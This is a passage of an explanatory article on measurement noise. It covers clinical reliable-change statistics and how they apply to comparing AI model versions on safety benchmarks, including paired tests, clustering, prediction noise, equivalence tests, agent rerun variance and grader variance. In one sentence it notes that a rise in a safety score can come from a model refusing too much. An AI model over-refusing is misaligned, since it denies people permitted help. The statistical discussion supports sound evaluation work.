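The ceiling also makes it much harder to show improvement than decline. Arcara and Bambini's test statistic for Narratives implies that the changes had an SD of about 1.9. With the practice gain included, 90% of people with no real change should fall between a loss of 1.7 points and a gain of 4.7. A loss of 2 points would therefore count as a decline, but an improvement would require a gain of 5. Nobody who starts at 52 or higher can gain 5 points, and at least three-quarters of the healthy adults started above 52.

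### Choosing people for comparison

In Huang and colleagues' study of carotid stenting, which widens a narrowed artery in the neck, healthy volunteers' verbal memory scores rose from 49.7 to 53.8 over about six months, on a scale with an SD of 10. Seventeen patients whose scans showed small new lesions after the procedure stayed at about 45. The patients' scores alone suggest no change, but they are about 4 points lower than they would be if the patients had improved as much as the volunteers. However, the groups' changes did not differ significantly overall.

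But healthy volunteers may gain more from practice than patients would have gained without the procedure. On a test that asked people to invent designs, the volunteers gained 10 points, while 21 patients who took medication and had no stent gained about 1. If the clinicians had compared stented patients only with the volunteers, they might have blamed the stent for a shortfall that also occurred in patients without a stent.

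People with some illnesses gain almost nothing from practice. *Practice effect and test-retest reliability of the Mini-Mental State Examination-2* reports on 60 people with dementia who took the same form twice. Their average score on the standard version rose from 13.7 to 14.4, about an eighth of a standard deviation. If patients like these took the invented memory test and gained nothing from practice, subtracting the 5 points that a healthy group gains would wrongly mark 18% of the patients who hadn't changed as worse.

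A missing practice gain can be informative. *One-year practice effects predict long-term cognitive outcomes in Parkinson's disease* treats the gain as a sign of how patients will do later. A clinician needs healthy controls to tell whether someone still learns normally from experience, but similar patients who did not have an operation are a better comparison for telling whether it did harm.

Controls also need to wait as long as the patient before their retest. If working-memory gains shrink at the estimated rate, controls retested after a week would gain about 4.8 points on a scale with an SD of 15, while an unchanged patient retested after a year would gain only about 0.9. Correcting the patient's score with the one-week figure would make the patient appear to have lost about 4 points.

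Conradi and colleagues met both conditions by taking their norms from epilepsy patients who had surgery. The corrections varied widely between tests. Patients recalled an average of 0.8 more words from a word list after surgery. When they redrew a complicated figure from memory, their average score rose from 14.4 to 18.7 points, or by 0.72 standard deviations. Under the standard formula, the practice correction reduces the drop in a patient's figure score needed to count as a decline from 9 points to 5.

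That gain is surprisingly large for a median gap of 18 months. The patients may have remembered that they would have to redraw the figure, but some may really have improved. The norms for this test came from 23 patients, 18 of whom no longer had disabling seizures. If part of the gain was recovery, subtracting all of it would make a patient who stayed the same look worse than they were.

Norms for young people with mutations in *PTEN*, a gene linked to tumors and autism, also come from people with the condition. *Longitudinal neurobehavioral profiles in children and young adults* followed its participants for two years but based these norms on retests after one year. Most average changes were close to zero, and several were negative. Average IQ fell by 1.6 points and average working memory by 2.8. These scores compare each child with others of the same age, so a child who learns more slowly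 than other children loses points even while improving. The average change may therefore combine gains from practice with losses from slower development, but it is still the right amount to subtract when a similar child is retested after a year.

In this study the cutoffs varied much more than the practice corrections did:

| Test | Retest reliability | Average change | 90% range for chance changes |
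|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive vocabulary | 0.97 | +1.3 | −10 to +13 |
| Full-scale IQ | 0.93 | −1.6 | −18 to +15 |
| Processing speed | 0.74 | +0.4 | −27 to +28 |

A fall of 15 points would therefore count as a decline on the vocabulary test but as noise on the other two. The result also depends on the confidence level. A 12-point rise in a child's working memory score counts as an improvement at the 80% level, where the cutoff is 10 points, but not at the 90% level, where it is 13. The article appears to swap the 80% and 90% ranges for one questionnaire, on planning and self-control, since the range it labels 90% is the narrower one.

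### Declines across a whole battery

A 90% range is designed to mark 5% of unchanged people as worse on each test. The actual share can differ slightly, even among the people used to build the norms. *Normative data and change scores on the CERAD Word List* retested cognitively healthy older adults after about 1.3 years and marked close to 5% as worse on total recall, but somewhat more on delayed recall.

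The larger problem is that clinicians give many tests. If a healthy person takes 10 independent tests twice, the chance of at least one "reliable" decline is 40%, and with 20 tests it is 64%. A person's results on different tests tend to rise and fall together, which lowers these chances to about 31% and 45% if the changes correlate at 0.3. A single decline in a large battery of tests is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong.

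*Cognitive outcomes following unilateral magnetic resonance–guided focused ultrasound thalamotomy for essential tremor* reports results for 55 people who had this brain procedure. Of these, 24 declined reliably on at least one measure, and 24 improved on at least one. Nobody declined on more than two measures, and the declines followed no consistent pattern across abilities. Chance could produce much of this, though the procedure may have harmed a few people.

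A clinician can require more than one decline before concluding that a patient is worse. With 20 independent tests, only about 8% of unchanged people would decline on three or more. But a patient with a real but narrow loss might decline on only one test. When the likely damage is known, it is better to choose the key test in advance. For example, surgery on the side of the brain that handles language often harms verbal memory, so a decline on a verbal memory test chosen before the operation is stronger evidence of real loss than a decline somewhere among the 20 or more scores in Conradi and colleagues' battery.

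## The statistics of comparing two model versions on the same questions

When two versions of a model answer the same 500 prompts, an evaluator gets 500 pairs of scores, rather than the single pair from a retested patient, and can estimate the noise from them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted the standard formulas to tests of language models, and much of the later work builds on that paper or disputes it.

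### From one score to a difference

Miller treats the items in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar items. A model's score on one item combines the average it would get by answering that item endlessly often with the luck of the one answer it gave. The standard error of the mean score covers both:

SE = √(variance of the item scores ÷ number of items)

When each answer either passes or fails, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share that passed. In the invented safety test, the old version answered 480 of 500 prompts safely and the new version 473, which gives standard errors of 0.88 and 1.01 points. If the two versions had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.88² + 1.01²), or 1.34 points. The fall of 1.4 points would then be 1.05 standard errors, less than the 1.96 needed at the usual 95% confidence level.

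But both versions answered the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one version's result from the other's on each item. The standard error of this *paired comparison* is

Paired SE = √(variance of the item-by-item differences ÷ number of items)

which equals √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂), where r is the correlation between the two versions' results across items. Temkin's error term for patients has the same form, with people in place of items.

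The two totals do not determine r. Suppose 20 answers turned unsafe and 13 turned safe. The 33 changes are 6.6% of the prompts and the net change is 1.4%, so the variance of the differences is 0.066 − 0.014². Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a paired standard error of 1.15 points. The z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error, is −1.22. This is the same kind of ratio as the reliable change index, and it falls well short of the cutoff.

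Other patterns of change could produce the same totals. The old version gave 20 unsafe answers, so at most 20 could have turned safe.

| Turned unsafe | Turned safe | Paired SE (points) | z | Chance of so uneven a split if neither version is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.53 | −2.66 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 13 | 1.15 | −1.22 | 30% |
| 27 | 20 | 1.37 | −1.02 | 38% |

Seven changes in one direction would be fairly good evidence of a decline, while 27 against 20 would be almost none.

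The last column comes from an exact form of McNemar's test (1947). Prompts on which both versions pass or both fail don't show which version is safer. If the versions are equally safe, each changed result is as likely to be a decline as an improvement. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided form that tests only for declines, which halves the percentages in the table. Using more than 20,000 questions, they detected a 0.3-point drop in a large Llama model's score after storing some of its intermediate results at lower precision.

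Pairing helps more when the two versions are more similar. Kübler and colleagues calculate that if both versions get about half the items right and disagree on 10% of all the items, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error 2.2 times too large. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that an unpaired comparison would need a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. (The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose own sample-size formula is paired.) In the safety example the ratio is only 1.36, because the two versions mostly failed on different prompts.

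Since only changed answers matter, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose answers never change. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping those would have missed 14% of the changes caused by one compression method and 11% of those caused by another. That is a good trade-off for checking compressed copies of a model, but it is riskier for a safety test of a retrained version, where the most worrying result would be an unsafe answer to a prompt that the old version always handled well.

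### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that every question is drawn independently. The reading test DROP asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller reports a standard error of 1.34 on DROP when the calculation allows for this grouping and 0.44 when it doesn't. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which puts 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the standard error is 1.62 with the grouping and 0.86 without it.

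For every pair of items in the same group, the *clustered standard error* adds the product of their differences from the mean. If items in a group tend to go well or badly together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. With groups of equal size m and a correlation of ρ within them, the variance is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large as it would be for independent items.

When comparing versions, grouping among the questions affects the standard error of the difference only if the *changes* in score within a group are correlated. A passage that both versions misread adds no noise to the difference. If the 500 safety prompts are 100 requests, each worded in five ways, and the changes correlate at 0.3 within a request, the standard error rises from 1.15 to 1.70 points.

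Adding more wordings of the same requests would then help much less than adding new requests. For this reason, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the number of sources part of planning a test. SWE-bench, for example, takes its software repairs from just 12 code repositories. The clustered formula also becomes unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations of small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its intervals contained the true score less often than they should have.

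### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives names to the two sources of chance in Miller's framework. *Prediction noise* arises because a model answers the same item differently each time. *Data noise* arises because the test contains these items and not others like them. Their variances add up to the total, but answering every item K times reduces only one of them:

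SE = √[(data variance + prediction variance ÷ K) ÷ number of items]

Miller illustrates this with items whose chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 100%. Prediction variance is then twice the data variance. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Evaluators need to average the answers to each item before calculating the standard error, because treating four answers to each of 500 items as 2,000 separate results repeats the mistake of ignoring groups.

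Running a benchmark repeatedly may do little to narrow the confidence interval on a single model's score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) reports results from running 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repeat runs would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model, because most of the variance came from differences in difficulty between problems.

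Comparing two models question by question removes the variation in difficulty that they share, but leaves the prediction noise of both. Wang measured the noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in these comparisons. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on software repairs.

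Pairing and repetition therefore work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 points to pass the 95% cutoff if the evaluator uses neither method. Using either one alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's data come only from tests of correct answers, and the analysis ignores groups of related items, so it is unclear whether the finding holds for safety tests. An evaluator can check this by running each version several times. Wang warns against estimating prediction noise from the spread of the few total scores. With 100 items and five runs, averaging the variance within each item instead gives an estimate whose own variance is about 500 times smaller.

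Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions ranges evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every item becomes a certain pass or a certain failure. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples, and the total for a single run stays the same. The change therefore replaces noise that repeated runs could average away with noise that they can't. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, show this pattern. Total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but it was mostly data noise at the lower setting and mostly prediction noise at the higher one.

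Changing the temperature can also change the average score. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer one time in ten at the normal setting may never get one at temperature zero, so testing at zero would hide a danger that users face. Temperature zero also doesn't make a model safe, as *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) recorded failures in about 5.5% of answers at that setting.

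### Whether the choice of items should count

If an evaluator's aim is to measure only benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on these 500 prompts, data noise is irrelevant. Wang considers this aim appropriate only in special cases, such as a list of important unsolved problems, because a test is normally meant to measure some wider ability. NIST accepts either aim but asks evaluators to state which one they have, because the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed set. Pooling all the repeated answers gives the wrong interval for both aims. In Zhou's data, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and half as wide as it should be for new ones.

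The choice can change the verdict on the safety test. Suppose that two runs of the old version disagree on 25 of the 500 prompts, or 5%, and that the new version is equally variable. For answers that pass or fail, this rate of disagreement equals the prediction variance of a difference between two runs. Of the total variance of 0.066, prediction noise then accounts for 0.050 and data noise for the remaining 0.016. If the evaluator runs each version ten times and the average fall is still 1.4 points, the results are:

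| Noise included | SE (points) | z |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction noise only | 0.32 | −4.4 |
| Prediction and data noise | 0.65 | −2.2 |

There would be overwhelming evidence that these prompts now get worse answers, and much weaker evidence, though still past the 95% cutoff, that the new version is less safe on requests of this kind.

Prediction noise is the right standard for judging only whether the model has changed, because an unchanged version has the same true score on any fixed set of prompts, however odd. For claims about how the model handles other requests, even including data noise may not be enough. Testers write safety prompts by hand or collect them from past failures, and no standard error covers the difference between those prompts and what users really ask.

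### The smallest change a test can detect

A z-score of −1.22 is weak evidence of a decline. Whether it is also evidence against one depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size. The *minimum detectable difference* is the true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a paired test with pass/fail answers, it is roughly

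2.80 × √(share of items that changed ÷ number of items)

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% cutoff, and 0.84, for the 80% power. In the safety example, this gives 2.80 × √(0.066 ÷ 500), or 3.2 points, which is a net loss of 16 safe answers.

As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, this figure is not a threshold for significance. An observed fall of 2.3 points would already pass the 95% cutoff, but a true fall of 2.3 points would produce an observed fall that large only about half the time. If the new version's true score is 1.4 points lower, a single run of 500 prompts has a 23% chance of detecting the drop, and the evaluator would need about 2,640 prompts to raise that chance to 80%.

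Many tests are much smaller. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 scenarios. If two versions differ on ten of them, the minimum detectable difference is about 18 points, and if they differ on all 45, it is 42 points.

Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions comes from a worked example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. When two models' scores on each question have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, but the example mistakenly reduces it by only a third. The correct number of questions is 727. The example also assumes no prediction noise. With the amount of noise in Miller's earlier illustration and one answer per question, the number rises to about 3,600.

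If new items cost no more than repeated answers, adding items is always better, because it reduces both kinds of noise. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions first and then on varied prompts. But good items are often expensive to write and check. Zhou derives the best number of repeats as

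√[(prediction variance ÷ data variance) × (cost of a new item ÷ cost of an answer)]

With the variances assumed above, if a new prompt costs 20 times as much as one more answer from each version, the best number of answers per prompt is about eight from each version. Evaluators can also repeat some items more than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for dividing the budget that narrowed intervals on a programming test by a median of 31% compared with random sampling.

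### "No significant change" and "no change"

A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference, so a result of "no significant difference" does not show that a new version is as safe as the old one. *PresenceBench* (2026) recorded 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one way of running its models and 1 in 72 under the ordinary way. The difference was not significant, but its 95% interval ran from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures under the first method to 15.7 points more. *PresenceBench* rightly claims neither that the first method is less safe nor that it is harmless.

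Showing that nothing important has changed requires a different test. The evaluator first fixes a margin, the largest change that would not matter. An *equivalence test* then starts from the assumption that the true change is larger than the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, one against a large fall and one against a large rise, each with a 5% chance of error. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval.

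In the safety example, the 90% interval runs from −3.3 to +0.5 points. Because it extends beyond the 3-point margin, the evaluator cannot conclude that the versions are equivalent. The results also failed to show a difference, so they support neither conclusion.

Evaluators often worry only about a decline. In that case they can use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only whether the new version is worse by more than the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this test for comparing a candidate model with a reference. In this example, the new version still fails because the lower limit of −3.3 points is outside the margin. For safety scores, though, a large rise may also matter, because it can come from the model refusing too much.

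The evaluator can also work backward from the data and report the tightest margin they support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different measurement. In the safety example, that margin would be 3.3 points. This figure describes the evidence well, but the evaluator cannot then treat it as the standard the model had to meet.

The number of prompts needed depends on the true difference. If the versions are equally safe and 6.6% of answers change, about 450 prompts give an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. An equivalence test with the same margin needs about 630. If the new version is 1.4 points less safe, which is still within the margin, either test needs about 1,600.

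*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of such sample sizes for models compressed to make them cheaper to run. The sizes depend on how many answers change, not on how hard the test is. For a 2-point margin, the table lists 2,164 questions for the general-knowledge test MMLU but only 749 for the harder science test GPQA, because compression changes fewer answers on GPQA. The formula behind the table fits a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test with those sample sizes would succeed about 60% of the time, not the stated 80%, and would need about 3,000 MMLU questions to reach 80%.

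Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. In public results from 1,707 comparisons, the typical share of answers that changed was about five times the typical net change in score. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the two models still got different questions right. About three-quarters of the more recent comparisons were like the safety example, with no detectable difference but not enough evidence to certify equivalence within 2 points.

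A large test can produce the opposite combination, a difference that is statistically significant but small. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four of the 12 models tested for equivalence scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, within the preset margin of 10. Repetition can have the same effect. Wang notes that averaging enough answers will make any consistent difference significant, even one between 60% and 61%.

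### Small tests and rare failures

The 1.96 in these calculations comes from the normal distribution. Averages of many independent results approximately follow this distribution, but Bowyer and colleagues argue that the approximation is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true scores. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often.

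The failure is most obvious when a model passes everything. If it answers 20 out of 20 prompts safely, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the evaluator were certain that it never fails. Bootstrapping, which estimates noise by repeatedly resampling the observed results, gives zero too, because every resample is also perfect. Bowyer and colleagues discuss three alternatives:

| Method | 95% interval after 20 safe answers out of 20 |
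|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson interval | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) interval | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian interval, all true scores equally likely beforehand | 83.9% to 99.9% |

They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score, since the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two versions. Their main simulations favor the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the simulations draw the true scores from the same distribution that those methods assume. In further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than intervals based on the normal distribution.

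Even a test with 500 prompts can be small, because only the 33 answers that changed show which version is safer. Of these, 20 got worse and 13 improved. If the two versions were equally safe, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 22% by the normal approximation and 30% by the exact calculation. A Bayesian calculation can estimate how likely the new version is to be less safe, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. If every possible balance between worsening and improving changes was equally likely beforehand, that probability is 89%. This sounds more alarming than "not significant", though both results come from the same data. The 89% doesn't measure how much less safe the new version is, and it would be lower if the calculation assumed that most updates barely affect safety.

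Very rare failures need their own calculation. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. For example, seeing no failures in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to public safety tests. With no failures on 520 prompts, the failure rate could be as high as 0.57%, and with none on 2,100 prompts, as high as 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times has a 73% chance of showing no failures on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT test.

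Repeating the prompts does not fully solve this. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts are not 3,000 independent trials, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. The repeated answers show how often the model fails on those prompts, but they provide little evidence about dangerous requests outside the set.

Comparing two versions is harder still. Suppose an update raises the failure rate tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%. On 300 prompts, both versions would get perfect scores about 19% of the time. If the old version has no failures, the new one needs at least five for even a one-sided McNemar test to be significant at the 5% level. The new version has only about a 2% chance of failing that many prompts.

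## How much scores vary when the model has not changed

Clinicians estimate the noise in a patient's scores by retesting people who should not have changed. The equivalent for AI is the *unchanged-model test*, in which an evaluator runs one version two or more times and compares the scores. The usual standard errors, calculated from a single run, predict part of the difference between runs, but they leave out things like server crashes and changes of grader. Reruns can include those too, if the evaluator lets them vary. Two runs an hour apart on the same machine, with the same grader, show little except the model's own randomness.

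### Agents that take many steps

Some of the best evidence comes from agents, models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. They ran each model with two harnesses (the software that gives an agent its tools and passes it the results) and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

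Across ten runs of the same combination with nothing changed, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Such ranges grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation (SD) is a better measure of this variation. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If a developer runs an unchanged agent with an SD of 1.5 twice, the two scores will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run is therefore weak evidence of progress.

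Setting the temperature to zero did not make any combination's scores steadier, and some varied more, though ten runs are too few to measure an SD precisely. The paper's abstract gives an SD above 1.5 points at that setting, but the detailed results range from 1.0 to 1.8. DeepSWE-preview also performed much worse at temperature zero. With one harness, its average score fell to 20.4%, from 31.4% at its usual temperature.

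Agents vary this much because each step depends on the ones before it. At the usual temperature, two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at the fifth token, and temperature zero only delayed this to the 56th. In one case, two temperature-zero runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to Django, a web framework, before their wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

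Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with an SD of 1.5 points between runs, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. Those figures cover only prediction noise, because the 500 tasks stay the same. For an agent that solves 34.4% of the tasks, the ordinary standard error of a single run is 2.1 points. Prediction noise with an SD of 1.5 points therefore accounts for about half of the variance, and data noise, from the choice of tasks, accounts for the rest.

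The variation often comes from a few tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks, with an average score of 90.8% and an SD of 1.8 points. Astra fully solved 42 tasks in every run and six in none, so only two tasks varied, each failing once. If both had failed completely in the same run, four scores would be identical and one would be 4 points lower, which gives an SD of 1.8.

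Less reliable agents have more tasks that they pass on some runs and fail on others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, which the researchers chose because it could finish many tasks but was inconsistent enough to show this variation. It passed the final check on all five runs in 15 of 32 scenarios, failed on all five in one, and had mixed results in the other 16. Even so, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. If a new version fails a scenario that the old version passed all five times, that is better evidence of a decline than if it fails one of the 16 with mixed results.

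Rankings can be steadier than scores when the agents' scores are far apart. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making software run faster, eight agents each did every task three times. GLM-5.2 scored 19.3%, 19.9% and 14.2% in the three rounds. The agents' standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the top two and the bottom one kept their places in every round. Only agents with similar scores changed places, and successive versions of one model are likely to have similar scores.

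### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting an agent's consistency alongside its accuracy. They use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), a statistic from psychology and medicine:

ICC = variance between questions ÷ (variance between questions + variance within questions)

Variance between questions reflects differences in difficulty, and variance within questions reflects how much the agent's results vary when it repeats a question. The ICC is like the reliability coefficient, with questions in place of people. Suppose two agents both average 73% on 100 questions. One always solves the same 73 questions and no others, so its ICC is 1 and its score never changes. The other has a 73% chance on every question, so its ICC is 0, and the standard error of the difference between two of its runs is 6.3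 points.

The researchers ran agents 64 times on each question of the GAIA test, which requires tools and several steps of reasoning, and the FRAMES test, which requires facts from several documents. They consider an ICC below 0.50 poor and one of 0.75 or more good. They argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but their own results show why this rule is unreliable.

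| Test | Model, with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.044 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.063 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.089 |

*The last column follows from the published ICCs and variances between questions.*

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's, yet its ICC was also twice as high. Mustahsan and colleagues read the higher ICC as greater consistency, but it is higher because GPT-5 did much better on some questions than on others. GPT-4o failed nearly everything, so its results had little room to vary, either between questions or between repeated runs. Like the ICC, the reliability coefficient can be higher for a model whose repeated results vary more.

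The variance within questions is more useful than the ICC for comparing versions, because it measures the noise directly. The hardest GAIA level has only 26 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two single runs of an unchanged GPT-5 would be 8.5 points. GPT-5's 37.6-point gain over GPT-4o is far larger than that, regardless of how the ICC changed.

An ICC from a few runs also tends to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, it was 0.43 after two runs and 0.30 after 64. The published formula uses the variance of the questions' average scores as the variance between questions, but with two runs, that figure still includes half of the variance within questions. Dividing the variance within questions by the number of runs, and subtracting the result from the variance of the averages, would correct this. Without that correction, the estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs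 on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

### Memory limits and crashed runs

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Each task runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done through typed commands, recommends how much of each to give a task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a system that shut a container down as soon as it exceeded those amounts. On that system, up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

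Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount made the test more reliable, mainly by preventing crashes caused by brief jumps in memory use. The score hardly rose, because most of the agents that crashed had not been heading for a correct solution. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes cannot explain all of the gain. The additional resources also let agents install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, which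 made some tasks easier and so changed what the test measured.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that the score was 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. It advises skepticism about differences below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the settings are known to match. A developer who moved to larger machines between two versions could easily report a gain of that size with no change in the model.

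Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they did not measure this. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on commercial models over two weeks in August 2026, and scores changed enough to alter the rankings. The paper suggests that models may improve and degrade after release, but it ran each model at most once a day, so it could not separate real changes from run-to-run noise. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped places, but they averaged 73% and 72%, and models with scores that close will often swap places by chance.

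### Graders and prompt wording

An AI grader that scores the same answers twice usually gives nearly the same total. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test that combines text and images, reports very little variation when a grader scored identical answers three times. But a grader's consistency can depend on which model's answers it is scoring. Larsen examined prompts where a model gave exactly the same reply five times. The grader gave mixed verdicts on 1 of 643 such prompts for a Llama model, but on 9 of 154 for a Qwen model.

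Switching to a different grader changes scores much more. Larsen had two AI models grade the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89%. The disagreements were mostly in one direction, with one grader counting 5.6% of the answers as full compliance with a harmful request and the other counting 8.3%. If an evaluator switched from the first grader to the second between versions, compliance would appear to rise by about half.

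Scores vary more on some prompts than on others. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), scores on prompts from the HarmEval test varied almost twice as much between scoring methods as scores on StrongREJECT prompts. HarmEval's makers selected prompts for toxic language, while StrongREJECT's makers chose prompts with specific answers that a grader could check.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, estimates how much each of these sources contributes. In one application, three AI graders scored 141 answers from a safety benchmark under several wordings of their instructions. General differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%, and the graders' different reactions to the wording added 12.4%. The wording's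 average effect across all graders accounted for less than 0.5%.

That last figure seems to conflict with *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, where changing one grader's instructions moved a model's measured rate of harmful answers by 24 points. One reason may be that the same wording can make one grader stricter and another more lenient. Those effects partly cancel in a panel of three, but not when there is only one grader.

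Messing finds that ordinary standard errors are 53 to 70% smaller than they should be in two applications, one on safety and the other on political ideology. The corrected errors are therefore about two to three times as large. Adding items does not solve the problem, because a strict grader is strict on all of them. In simplified form,

SE = √(item variance ÷ number of items + grader variance ÷ number of graders)

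Suppose differences in graders' general strictness shift the score on the invented safety test with a standard deviation of 3 points. The new version's ordinary standard error was 1.0 point.

| Prompts | Graders | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 3 | 2.0 |

Adding two graders cuts the error by more than a third, while using a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces it. A larger test can be more misleading, because it produces a narrower interval around a result that still depends on one grader. Messing shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. When AI graders replaced the people, 95% intervals from one grader and one wording worked reasonably well for 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average across all graders and wordings only 78% of the time.

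A few graders are usually enough. On the safety benchmark, Messing projects that three graders with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design but reduce the error by only another 5%.

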